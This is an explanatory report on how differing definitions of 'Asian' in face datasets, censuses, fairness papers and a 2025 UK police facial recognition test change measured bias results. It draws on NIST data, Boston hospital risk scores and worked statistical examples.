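| UTKFace | "Asian", apart from Indian | A separate Indian group |
| Local Law 144 | People with origins in East, Southeast or South Asia | Under Asian |
| Census, England, 2021 | All five tick-boxes under the heading | Under Asian |

"Indian" in the face datasets could mean people from India or from the whole subcontinent, and annotators might label a Pakistani or Bangladeshi face differently depending on which meaning they had in mind.

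### Do datasets with the same labels agree?

Two face datasets might both have a group called Asian, meant to cover the same people, and still classify the same face differently. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) measured how often this happens across four datasets used to study fairness in computer vision (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW). All four had groups for Black, White, South Asian and East Asian people, under slightly different names. Khan and Fu combined FairFace's Southeast Asian faces with its East Asian ones.

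Khan and Fu could not ask the original annotators to label each other's pictures, so they trained a classifier on each of the four datasets to approximate how its annotators labelled faces. Each classifier was trained on 80% of the labelled faces in its dataset. All four classifiers then labelled the same faces.

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on its own dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
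|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Every classifier did worse on datasets other than the one it was trained on, but none did badly enough to suggest that the datasets had nothing in common. Performance dropped the most for the classifier trained on BFW, which had 20,000 pictures of only 800 people. Khan and Fu conclude that the number of different people in a dataset matters more than the number of pictures.

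#### Different rules or unfamiliar faces?

The drop in accuracy could mean that annotators of different datasets followed different rules, or that a classifier was tested on faces unlike any in its training data. To distinguish between these explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. They then compared the level of agreement among the three classifiers from the same dataset with that among the four from different datasets.

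They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the fact that classifiers will sometimes agree by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P* is how often two classifiers agree on average, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If pairs of classifiers agree on 80% of faces and would agree on 25% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.73.

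Classifiers trained on the same dataset agreed more than the mixed group did, with average scores between 3% and 9% higher, although each was trained on far fewer pictures. LAOFIW was an exception, as its three classifiers agreed less than the mixed group. Khan and Fu take the overall result as evidence that the datasets follow conflicting rules. That is plausible, but the test can't fully confirm it, because three classifiers trained on similar pictures may also make the same mistake about an unfamiliar face, which would count as agreement.

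BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person. A further check showed that the classifiers agreed about nearly every photograph of some people and kept disagreeing about others. If poor lighting or odd angles had caused the disagreements, the disputed photographs would have been spread thinly over everybody.

#### The least consistent groups

The classifiers agreed most about people labelled Black. They agreed least about people labelled White, and only slightly more about people labelled South Asian. The table gives kappa for the faces in each dataset.

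| Group | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Khan and Fu suspected that the datasets showed high agreement about Black and Asian faces because they contained a narrow, stereotyped range of such faces. To test this, they collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, choosing two groups that live far apart for each broad category.

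| Broad category | More consistent group | Kappa | Less consistent group | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Korean | 0.96 | Filipino | 0.47 |
| White | Icelandic | 0.94 | Sardinian | 0.49 |
| Black | Gambian | 0.89 | Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| South Asian | Bengali | 0.70 | Balochi | 0.35 |

Khan and Fu advise using kappa mainly for comparison, and that advice applies here because the usual formula calculates chance agreement from how often each label occurs. If nearly every Korean face is labelled Asian, chance agreement is close to 100% and a single dissenting label can reduce kappa to about zero. A score of 0.96 makes sense only if the researchers used a fixed rate of chance agreement. If that rate was one in four, two classifiers agreed on about 97% of Korean faces and 60% of Filipino ones.

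The samples are small, at 27 to 49 pictures per group, and came from lists of public figures, festivals and travel photography, so they can't support precise estimates for whole peoples. But the gap between Koreans and Filipinos is far too wide to be explained by rounding or a few unusual pictures. Filipinos were also among the groups that split between two headings on the 2001 census form in England and Wales, although that split came from respondents' own choices.

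The great improvement in vision models since 2021 doesn't make the finding obsolete, because Khan and Fu used classifiers to measure labels, and the labels stay the same until someone revises them. A better model trained on the same pictures would learn the same annotators' habits, perhaps more accurately.

### How often researchers explain their choice

Abdu and colleagues later looked at what researchers write about their categories, and sorted the 60 FAccT papers by the groups each paper used. Some papers appear in more than one row.

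| Racial groups used | Papers |
|---|---|
| None, though the paper discusses race | 24 |
| Left abstract, for a later user to fill in | 12 |
| Black and White | 11 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| White and non-White | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The most common scheme, Black and White, leaves out Asian people. Schemes that divide people into White and non-White, or Black and non-Black, merge them with other groups. The eight papers with more than two races used nine different lists between them, and five of those lists included an Asian group.

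Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their categories, including nine of the 24 that used specific groups. The reasons included relevance to the setting, the groups already present in the data, earlier research, and technical limits. For example, some algorithms can compare only two groups at a time, so researchers sorted people into "White" and "not White".

Only three of the 24 papers explained how they classified people of mixed race. One created a mixed group, another put them under "other", and the third left them out. The paper with the mixed group also used three lists of groups in turn. The first list included Asian and Hispanic but the second did not, and readers could not tell whether those people had been counted under "Other" or dropped from the analysis.

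Abdu and colleagues accept that papers use different groups, because different settings may call for different groups. But they worry that a researcher who doesn't have to explain the choice could pick the groups that make a system look fair. They want researchers to explain in every paper why their groups suit the problem they are studying.

These counts cover one conference between 2018 and 2020, and a single researcher did the coding. Abdu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at the conference have since become more critical of their own practices. Earlier and later assessments reached similar conclusions. Hanna and colleagues had already complained that researchers often adopt racial categories with little attention to where they came from or whether they suit the test. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, still found that researchers paid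 little attention to justifying their choice of categories, and even less to how categories shift with the setting of a dataset or model.

### "Asian" in America and in Britain

When a label is undefined, readers supply their own meaning, which differs between countries. Lee and Ramakrishnan studied what Americans mean by "Asian" in a telephone survey in late 2016 and early 2017. They interviewed 4,393 Asian American adults, who could choose English, Spanish or one of ten Asian languages, and about 2,000 people from other groups. Interviewers read out a list of peoples in random order and asked whether each was very likely, somewhat likely or not likely to be "Asian or Asian American". The table gives the share who answered very or somewhat likely, weighted to match the population.

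| People asked about | All respondents | White respondents | Asian respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 81% | 83% | 89% |
| Japanese | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Korean | 78% | 80% | 87% |
| Filipino | 70% | 70% | 86% |
| Indian | 46% | 44% | 74% |
| Pakistani | 37% | 37% | 57% |
| Arab or Middle Eastern | 31% | 29% | 38% |

Most Americans did not classify Indians as Asian, although the US government does. In total, 38% said Indians were not likely to be Asian, and the rest of this majority were unsure. Responses about Pakistanis were not statistically different from those about Arabs and Middle Easterners, whom the researchers had included as a non-Asian comparison.

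South Asian respondents disagreed with the majority, with 94% of Indians counting Indians as Asian and 92% of Pakistanis counting Pakistanis as Asian. Chinese, Japanese, Filipino and Vietnamese respondents were all less sure about both groups than about East Asians. Younger and better-educated Americans gave answers closer to the official definition, so usage may have shifted since the survey. Time spent in the United States made no clear difference.

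In ordinary British usage, by contrast, "Asian" more often means South Asian, as people who objected to moving the Chinese tick box told ONS in 2007. Their objections are much weaker evidence than a national survey, and they show the direction of the difference more reliably than its size.

The official definitions have converged, and both the American standard and the current British census headings put Indian and Chinese people under "Asian". A British and an American researcher could agree on the official definition and still picture different people when they read a score for "Asian" in an evaluation that doesn't define the term.

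#### Using a test in another country

BBQ's Asian names already leave out many Asian people in the United States, where Lee and Ramakrishnan put South Asians at 27% of the Asian population. In England and Wales, 74% of people under the Asian heading in 2021 were Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi. A British employer that relied on BBQ's name questions to check a chatbot for bias against Asian people would be testing it on names that few British Asians have, although none of these sources reports such a test.

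A British version of BBQ would need new questions as well as new names such as "Patel" and "Hussain". Each BBQ question targets a documented stereotype that the researchers chose for its relevance to the United States, and British prejudices about Pakistanis may not match American prejudices about Chinese people. Parrish and colleagues warn against treating a low score as evidence that a model would look unbiased in another culture.

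Group labels could also mislead because their meanings can differ between countries. A British user who writes "an Asian man" may well mean someone of Pakistani or Indian background, while a model that learned mostly from American text may associate the phrase with someone of Chinese or Korean background. The same question would then test a stereotype about different people in each country.

The face dataset UTKFace has separate groups for Indian and Asian faces, while the "Asian" heading in the 2001 census of England and Wales excluded people who ticked "Chinese". A British figure based on the 2001 definition and an error rate for "Asian" faces in UTKFace would therefore describe two groups with hardly anyone in common.

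## How the definition of a group changes a bias result

Most definitions of "Asian" overlap more than those two do. How much a bias result changes between definitions depends on each detailed group's error rate and on how many people from that group are in the test.

### The reported rate is a weighted average

The error rate for a broad group is the sum of the rates for its detailed groups, each multiplied by that group's share of the people tested:

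$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here *R* is the rate reported for the heading, *r<sub>k</sub>* is the rate for detailed group *k*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is that group's share of the test cases under the heading. The shares add up to 1. Suppose 80 of 100 test cases come from a group with a 2% error rate and 20 from a group with a 7% error rate. The reported rate is 3%. If the next test has 20 cases from the first group and 80 from the second, the reported rate is 6%, although the system is the same.

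The shares must count only cases where the error could occur. For wrong rejections, that means genuine applicants, because a system can't wrongly reject an impostor.

Leaving a group out of a definition gives it a weight of zero. If a tester adds group *c* to a heading, and it then makes up a share *w<sub>c</sub>* of the enlarged heading, the new rate is

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + w_c\,(r_c - R_{\text{old}})$$

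Adding a group therefore changes the average most when the group is large and its error rate is far from the old average. If all the detailed groups have the same error rate, the average stays the same whichever of them count as Asian.

### An invented example

Suppose a company tests a system that checks selfies against passport photographs, and it wrongly rejects 2% of White applicants. All the error rates in the table are invented, but the shares come from the 2021 census of England and Wales.

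| Detailed group | Error rate | Share of "Asian", 2001 definition | Share of "Asian", 2011 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 2% | 36.8% | 33.8% |
| Pakistani | 2% | 31.3% | 28.8% |
| Bangladeshi | 2% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| Other Asian | 4% | 19.2% | 17.6% |
| Chinese | 8% | Not included | 8.1% |

The company has decided to investigate any group whose error rate is more than 1.25 times the White rate. Whether it investigates the Asian group depends on how "Asian" is defined and on the make-up of the test set.

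| Make-up of the test set | Definition | Error rate for "Asian" | Ratio to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census proportions | 2001 | 2.4% | 1.2 |
| Census proportions | 2011 | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| Equal numbers from each detailed group | 2001 | 2.5% | 1.25 |
| Equal numbers from each detailed group | 2011 | 3.6% | 1.8 |

Chinese people make up only 8% of those counted under the heading in the census, but including them pushes the ratio over the limit. Their error rate was 8%, but with census proportions, any rate above about 3.8% would have pushed the ratio over.

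The make-up of the test set has a similar effect. Under the 2011 definition, switching from census proportions to equal numbers from each subgroup raises the ratio from 1.4 to 1.8, because the share of Chinese people in the Asian test cases rises from 8% to 20%. Two companies could therefore report quite different disparities for the same system under the same definition.

In the example, the 2001 definition is the 2011 one without the Chinese box. But the 2001 census also seems to have counted many Filipino and Japanese people outside the Asian heading, so the actual difference between the definitions is somewhat larger.

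A 2025 police facial recognition test used two definitions of "Asian". If the system has also changed between two tests, an evaluator has to separate the effect of that change from the effect of the change in weights.

### Gaps that cancel

A broad group can show no disparity even when every group within it is treated differently from the comparison group. Suppose a second invented system wrongly rejects 4% of White applicants, 2% of Indian applicants and 6% of Chinese applicants. If the test includes equal numbers of Indian and Chinese applicants, the error rate for "Asian" applicants is 4%, the same as for White applicants. But Chinese applicants are wrongly rejected 1.5 times as often as White applicants, and Indian applicants half as often.

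If the tester now removes Chinese people from the "Asian" category, Asian applicants appear to do twice as well as White ones. Even with a fixed definition, an update that cut the Indian rate to 1% and raised the Chinese rate to 7% would leave the Asian figure at 4%, so a company that tracked only that figure would see no change.

In one test, an average hid opposite differences between two languages, although it combined types of bias rather than ethnic groups. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compares eleven language models in English and Mandarin. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was almost the same in both languages (0.133 in English and 0.128 in Mandarin), but gender bias was about twice as large in Mandarin (0.154 against 0.079). The three categories of bias had equal numbers of results, so the other two must have averaged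 about 0.160 in English and 0.115 in Mandarin, which nearly cancelled the difference in gender bias.

### Face recognition by country of birth

The best evidence of large differences within "Asian" comes from face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that developers submit to it. In one 2019 experiment, meant mostly to measure how often software mistakes one person for another, researchers ran 126 algorithms on about 195 billion pairs of photographs, each pair showing two different people. The photographs came from applications for US immigration benefits and showed 696,288 people, according to NIST.

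The software gives each pair a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that it wrongly reports as matches. The researchers chose each algorithm's threshold to give about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons on a separate set of US police mugshots, then used that threshold for everyone.

The immigration photographs had no ethnicity labels, so Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, used country of birth instead. They chose 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a more reasonable stand-in for ethnicity. For one algorithm, the false match rate between people of the same sex and country of birth was about 50 times as high for Vietnam as for Poland.

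The table gives results for two algorithms from that study and a third from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide updated in December 2025. Each figure is a rate per 100,000 comparisons between two men from the same country and age group. The men were aged 35 to 50 in the first two tests and 20 to 35 in the third.

| Country of birth | imperial_002 | yitu_003 | innovatrics_011 |
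|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| India | 26 | 4.5 | 27 |
| Pakistan | 16 | 3.4 | 19 |
| China | 102 | 3.0 | 26 |
| Philippines | 129 | 30 | 50 |
| Vietnam | 148 | 11 | 63 |

With the algorithm imperial_002, Chinese men had nearly four times the false match rate of Indian men. With yitu_003, from the Chinese developer Yitu, Chinese men had about two-thirds the rate of Indian men. With innovatrics_011, the rates were almost equal. Adding Chinese men to a group of Indian men would therefore sharply raise the group's average false match rate for the first algorithm, lower it for the second and hardly change it for the third.

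So evaluators can't adjust for a change of definition with one standard correction, as they might if Chinese faces always produced four times as many errors. They need results for the detailed groups from the same algorithm. Grother and colleagues found that false match rates were usually highest for people from East Asia and Africa, with somewhat smaller increases for South Asians. However, several, but not all, of the algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces.

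#### Pairing people within a broad group

Face recognition is more complicated because each test case is a pair of people. If a tester merges Indian and Chinese men into one group and pairs them at random, half the pairs will contain one man from each country. Software rarely confuses the two men in these mixed pairs. For imperial_002, their false match rate was about 0.4 per 100,000.

The simple average of the Indian and Chinese rates for imperial_002 is 64 per 100,000. If the two groups were merged in equal numbers and the men paired at random, the rate would be about 32. Merging would thus halve the apparent problem, even though the men are the same and the software is just as likely to confuse two Chinese men or two Indian men. The weighted-average formula still works, but the tester has to weight by the share of each type of pair, not by the number of people.

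#### NIST's current groups

NIST still reports East and South Asia separately because, NIST says, a single group for Asia would be too coarse, combining people with different physical features. The results table on NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, last updated in March 2025, has a column for each region's false match rate relative to Eastern Europe.

Each regional rate in that table is the geometric mean of ten rates, one for each combination of sex and five age groups. Each combination has equal weight, however many photographs it contains. A geometric mean reduces the influence of very high values. For the Indian and Chinese men in the imperial_002 results, it would be 52 per 100,000, compared with an ordinary average of 64. Two evaluators with identical detailed results can therefore publish different regional figures by choosing different averages.

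Even the narrower labels vary between NIST's tests. In 2019, "South Asia" meant India, Iran, Iraq and Pakistan, while "East Asia" included the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. In its current database-search tests, NIST defines South Asia as Afghanistan, Bangladesh, India, Myanmar, Nepal and Pakistan, and East Asia as China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. The change could matter for yitu_003, which in 2019 averaged 12.6 false matches per 100,000 across the six East Asian countries but 8.9 across only China, Japan and Korea.

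The database searches use a different measure, the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match above the threshold. For one algorithm, NIST reports a rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another, the difference was no more than threefold.

Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the make-up of the database. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many similar people to match by mistake. If false positives rise in proportion to that number, the gap would still be about 60-fold with equal numbers of each group, far too large for the database alone to explain. NIST cautions that false positives don't rise in proportion for every algorithm.

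### Hospital risk scores

Large differences within broad groups also occur in medicine. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) compared four broad racial groups with 26 detailed ones, using data from about 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients to one Boston hospital. The patients reported their own race, and many gave a detailed group such as "Asian - Chinese".

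The researchers trained three risk scores on the hospital's data and tested them alongside two that doctors already used. The scores predicted whether a patient would need a hospital bed, would die or need intensive care soon after arrival, or would return within three days. The researchers measured performance by the false positive rate, the false negative rate, and two measures of how well a score ranks patients by risk.

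In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, the performance of the trained scores varied more among the detailed groups inside the broad groups than between the broad groups, sometimes more than twice as much. A study that compared only Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients would have missed much of this variation.

In 6 of the 12 combinations, at least one detailed group within the Asian group differed significantly from the overall Asian figure. Korean and Southeast Asian patients were often the outliers. The weighted-average formula applies to the two error rates but not to the ranking measures, because a ranking of all Asian patients also compares Indian patients with Chinese ones.

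Small groups tend to produce more scattered results, which could have exaggerated the variation inside the broad groups. Movva and colleagues checked for this by shrinking the broad groups to the average size of the detailed ones. The variation between the broad groups was still smaller than the variation inside them in the same nine combinations, so group size doesn't seem to explain the finding.

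Some of the variation arises because the detailed groups differed in how often their members were admitted, not because the model predicts poorly for some patients. Both error rates and one of the ranking measures tend to vary with the admission rate. The other ranking measure, which depends less on that rate, showed fewer differences. But the relationship between symptoms and outcomes also varied within every broad group, both for admission and for death or intensive care, so admission rates explain only part of the variation. The patients all came from one emergency department, so the figures for particular groups may not carry over to other hospitals.

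### Language models

Some recent tests of language models also divide "Asian" into smaller groups. *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs* (2025) examines how GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, represents 21 Asian American groups in health data. The researchers followed the US Census Bureau's breakdown because medicine and public health already use similar groups. They tested only one model, and the face recognition results are a reason not to assume that others would show the same pattern.

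Other benchmarks separate languages. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) introduces a question-answering test for Filipino, and similar tests exist for Chinese and Korean. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) tests for cultural bias across several Asian languages.

These benchmarks can reveal problems that an English test would miss, but their scores don't fit easily into the weighted-average formula. A model may score worse on a Korean test than on a Filipino one because the questions are harder or concern different stereotypes. To measure a disparity between Korean and Filipino people, a tester would need to give the model comparable questions about both. A language test also can't replace a test of how a model treats people of Korean background who use English.

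### What detail costs

Dividing a test set into smaller groups makes each group's result less certain. A common way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If the test were repeated many times and an interval calculated each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The table gives the intervals for a large and a small group with the same measured error rate. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula when errors are few.

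| People tested | Errors | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

If the White error rate is known to be 2%, the larger test gives good evidence that this group's error rate is higher. The smaller test does not, because its interval includes 2%. That interval also includes rates nearly five times as high, so the result is not evidence that the system treats the groups equally.

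A false negative rate is calculated only from people who had the outcome, so even a large group can provide few useful cases. Movva and colleagues had data on 774 visits by Korean patients, but only about 3% of all patients returned within three days. At that rate, the false negative rate for Korean patients would be based on about 23 people. This may help explain why the study found no significant differences in false negative rates within the Asian group for the two rarer outcomes.

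Comparing more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a tester compares 26 groups and uses the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>26</sup>, or 74%, assuming that the comparisons are independent and no real differences exist. With five groups, it is 23%.

Movva and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons. For 26 comparisons, the cut-off falls from 5% to about 0.2%. This keeps false alarms rare but makes real differences harder to detect, especially in small groups. The correction becomes much stricter as the number of comparisons grows, and the researchers had to correct for 149,630 when they looked for diagnoses that were unusually common in each detailed group.

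Some people also can't be placed in a detailed group. In the Boston data, "Asian" was the only answer recorded for 39% of visits by Asian patients. The researchers kept these patients as a separate group, which avoided guessing their background but left a large group whose make-up is unknown. Dropping them would have changed the weights of the other groups.

Testers who can choose whom to recruit can improve their estimates for small groups by recruiting more people from them. In the invented passport example, a test of 1,000 Asian people in census proportions would include only about 81 Chinese people. Testing 200 people from each of the five detailed groups would give a more precise estimate of the Chinese error rate. The tester could then weight the five results by census share, which would give an error rate of 2.8% for "Asian" instead of the 3.6% that comes from weighting the groups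 equally.

In that example, the change would barely reduce the precision of the estimate for the broad group. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples, would rise from 0.52 to 0.54 percentage points.

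## Two definitions of "Asian" in a 2025 police facial recognition test

UK police forces search the Police National Database for the faces of unknown suspects, often using a still from a security camera or phone. They run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). In 2025, Cognitec's software returned the photographs that looked most similar, and trained staff judged whether any showed the same person.

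The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested police facial recognition software for the Home Office. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), gives separate error rates for Asian, Black and White people, but it contains two lists of who counts as Asian, only one of which includes Chinese people.

### How the test worked

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited in 2022 from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Of these volunteers, 98 described themselves as Asian, 111 as Black, 168 as White, and 24 as being of mixed or other backgrounds. The pictures ranged from custody-style portraits to selfies. The laboratory searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of the three main groups.

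In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the volunteer. With no minimum similarity score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was wrong. The share of these searches that returned a match is the false positive identification rate, which the table shows for different minimum similarity scores.

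| Threshold | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | True matches found, all volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, where the laboratory tested the differences for statistical significance, the Asian rate was 100 times the White rate. That ratio is unreliable because White volunteers accounted for roughly 1,640 of the searches, so their 0.04% rate represents about one false match, and a second would have halved the ratio. The gap of 4 percentage points is much more reliable. The Asian rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, and a difference this large between White volunteers and the other two groups would arise by chance less than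 once in a thousand tests. At lower thresholds the ratio shrinks to about 8 and then to about 4, while the gap grows to 32 percentage points.

Asian volunteers also had the highest true match rate, 98% at a threshold of 0.9, compared with 91% for White volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. The software can therefore recognise people from one group very well and still confuse them with strangers far more often than it does people from other groups.

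The 5.5% for Black volunteers is an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The laboratory also split the Asian figure by sex (3.0% for women and 5.3% for men) but did not give separate results for Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi or Chinese people.

### Which volunteers counted as Asian

In the section that explains its ethnic groups, the National Physical Laboratory defines "Asian" by four police codes: A1 for Indian, A2 for Pakistani, A3 for Bangladeshi and A9 for any other Asian background. Its tables of volunteers and custody photographs add a fifth code, A4, with no explanation.

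The Criminal Justice System Exchange's *Notification of Change*, which set a data standard for criminal justice agencies in March 2018, defines code A4 as Chinese and notes that Chinese had moved from the "Other" group to "Asian". The older code for Chinese was O1, under "Chinese or other ethnic group". Chief Inspector Kevin Bowsher's *The code systems used within the Metropolitan Police Service* (2007), prepared for London's police authority, lists O1 and has no A4. Bowsher's list follows the 2001 census form for England and Wales, and the 2018 standard follows the 2011 form.

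The four-code definition is therefore the 2001 definition. The laboratory's bibliography suggests that it got into the 2025 report through Bowsher's briefing, which is the source cited for the codes. For its tables, the laboratory instead cites the Office for National Statistics' five broad groups from the 2021 census.

This looks accidental. The White group has the same discrepancy, with W3, the code the 2018 standard introduced for Gypsies and Irish Travellers, missing from the definition but included in the tables. When the laboratory adjusts its results to match the national population, it uses 9.3% as the Asian share, which is the 2021 census figure including Chinese people. The companion report, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), repeats both lists. It also attributes the population figures to the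 2001 census in the text but to the 2021 census in a footnote.

The best evidence comes from the test for which the laboratory first collected the photographs. Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) defines "Asian" as Bangladeshi, Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and other Asian. Mansfield used that grouping to recruit volunteers, select custody photographs and analyse the results. His test had 53 Asian women and 45 Asian men, the same numbers as the 2025 test.

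The published rates also allow a rough check on whether the laboratory dropped anyone from the 2025 analysis. At a threshold of 0.7, the false positive rate was 48.0% for Asian women, 38.6% for Asian men and 43.7% overall. For the overall rate to be 43.7%, women must have made up about 54% of the Asian group, which matches 53 women out of 98. Removing Chinese volunteers could have changed that share, but not if they were few or included similar proportions of women and men.

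The 4.0% therefore probably includes any Chinese volunteers who took part. But the laboratory does not give the number of volunteers under each code, so it is unclear how many were Chinese, if any. Someone who has only the 2025 report can't tell whether Chinese people were eligible for the Asian group.

### How much the definition could matter

The effect of including a group depends on its size and error rate, as the weighted-average formula shows. The laboratory published neither figure for Chinese volunteers. If Chinese people made up the same share of the Asian volunteers as of the Asian population in the 2021 census, eight volunteers would have been Chinese.

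The standard error suggests that a small number of people produced most of the false positives. It would be about the same size if 12 of the 98 Asian volunteers were falsely matched in a third of their searches and the other 86 never were. In that case, leaving out the eight Chinese volunteers would raise the Asian rate from about 4% to 4.4% if none of them were among the 12, or lower it to 1.5% if all of them were.

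Either figure is far above the White rate of 0.04%, so the finding that the software produced more false positives for Asian people than for White people holds under both definitions. But the figures can't support a claim about Chinese people or South Asians in particular. The Chinese rate would be zero in the first case and one in three in the second. NIST's results can't narrow that range, because the difference between Chinese and Indian men varied so much across algorithms.

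A Chinese volunteer's chance of a false match also depends on how many of the roughly 60,000 Asian custody photographs show Chinese people, and the laboratory doesn't give that number either. It selected the photographs by ethnic group and deliberately left out the "Other" group. If the Metropolitan Police had filed older photographs of Chinese detainees under O1 and never recoded them, the laboratory would have left those photographs out. The test would then have understated how often the software confuses Chinese people with each other when it searches a database that includes more of them.

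### The same faces and other algorithms

The laboratory has run largely the same photographs through software from two other companies. Mansfield tested an NEC product, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. The National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's algorithm, which the Home Office had chosen for a new national service.

Each company's software has its own scoring scale, so results at the same threshold aren't comparable. The table instead shows results at settings where their overall false positive rates are fairly close.

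| Algorithm and threshold | All volunteers | White | Asian | Black | Ratio, Asian to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.8 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 100 |
| Idemia, 2212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.6 |
| Idemia, 2010 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 1.8 |

The ethnic differences for Idemia were not statistically significant at either setting. Police also would not need to use those settings. The highest score for a false match was 3,051 and the lowest for a true match was 3,981, so any threshold between them gave no false or missed matches on these photographs.

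NEC's software also ranked the right person first in every search of still photographs. Police used it for these searches without a threshold, so Mansfield did not report a comparable false positive rate. He instead counted the volunteers who received unusually high scores against strangers. Four Asian, 11 Black and 2 White volunteers had scores of 0.56 or above. These are counts of people, not searches, so they can't go in the same table.

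The Cognitec and Idemia tests used the same photographs and the same 98 Asian volunteers, so a change in recruitment can't explain why the ratio was 100 in one and 1.6 in the other. The laboratory hasn't published the number of Chinese volunteers, but it was the same in both tests. If the laboratory also grouped the Chinese volunteers the same way in both analyses, the difference comes from the software.

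If an algorithm makes no errors, every detailed group has an error rate of zero, so the definition of "Asian" doesn't affect the result. But zero errors is weak evidence about a very small group. If a quarter of Chinese people were prone to false matches, a random sample of eight Chinese people would include nobody prone to them about 10% of the time.

A fixed set also keeps its original limitations. Mansfield left mixed and other ethnic groups out of the ethnic comparisons to recruit more people from the three main ones, and the later tests left them out too. The photographs are mostly clear pictures taken in July and August 2022, while a police search may start from a blurred video still. The set has also changed slightly. The Home Office calls the data "similar, but not identical" to those in the NEC test, and the number of volunteers fell from 405 to 401, although the number of Asian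 volunteers stayed the same.

### Why old codes stay in use

Bowsher explains why British police keep two kinds of ethnicity code. Officers had long recorded a person's ethnic appearance, using a short list. The inquiry into the racist murder of Stephen Lawrence recommended that stop and search records include the person's own description of their ethnicity. In 2002 the chief officers' association told forces to collect it using the 16 groups from the 2001 census. Officers also kept the appearance codes, because they can't ask a suspect who has run away for their ethnicity.

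The appearance codes, which keep Chinese people separate from Asian people, have changed little. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1980) confirms that the Metropolitan Police already had one code for Indian and Pakistani people and another for Chinese and Japanese people. The force says its custody and crime systems still record both the ethnicity a person gives and the one an officer assigns. A Chinese detainee can therefore be Asian in the self-defined field but not in the officer's.

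Bowsher says the police could not simply merge the systems because the groups don't match, so nobody can convert an appearance code into a census group. Bowsher adds that one force can't change a national system, such as the Police National Computer, unless the other forces and the Home Office agree.

Similar obstacles may explain why the criminal justice standard adopted the 2011 census groups only in 2018, and even then not everyone switched at once. In 2021 the Traveller Movement was still arguing, in *Gypsies and Travellers in Ethnic Monitoring Systems of Police Forces*, for the 18-group list over the 16-group one.

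Some health records have kept the 2001 groups even longer. Community Pharmacy England's *Coding to be used to record the ethnic group of people* (April 2026), a list for pharmacies, still puts Chinese under "Chinese or other ethnic group" and keeps the section letters from the 2001 census form.

OpenSAFELY's *Ethnicity* (2020), a code list for analysing general practice records, also keeps Chinese separate from its Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi codes. But it labels the broad group "South Asian", so readers are much less likely to assume the group includes Chinese people.

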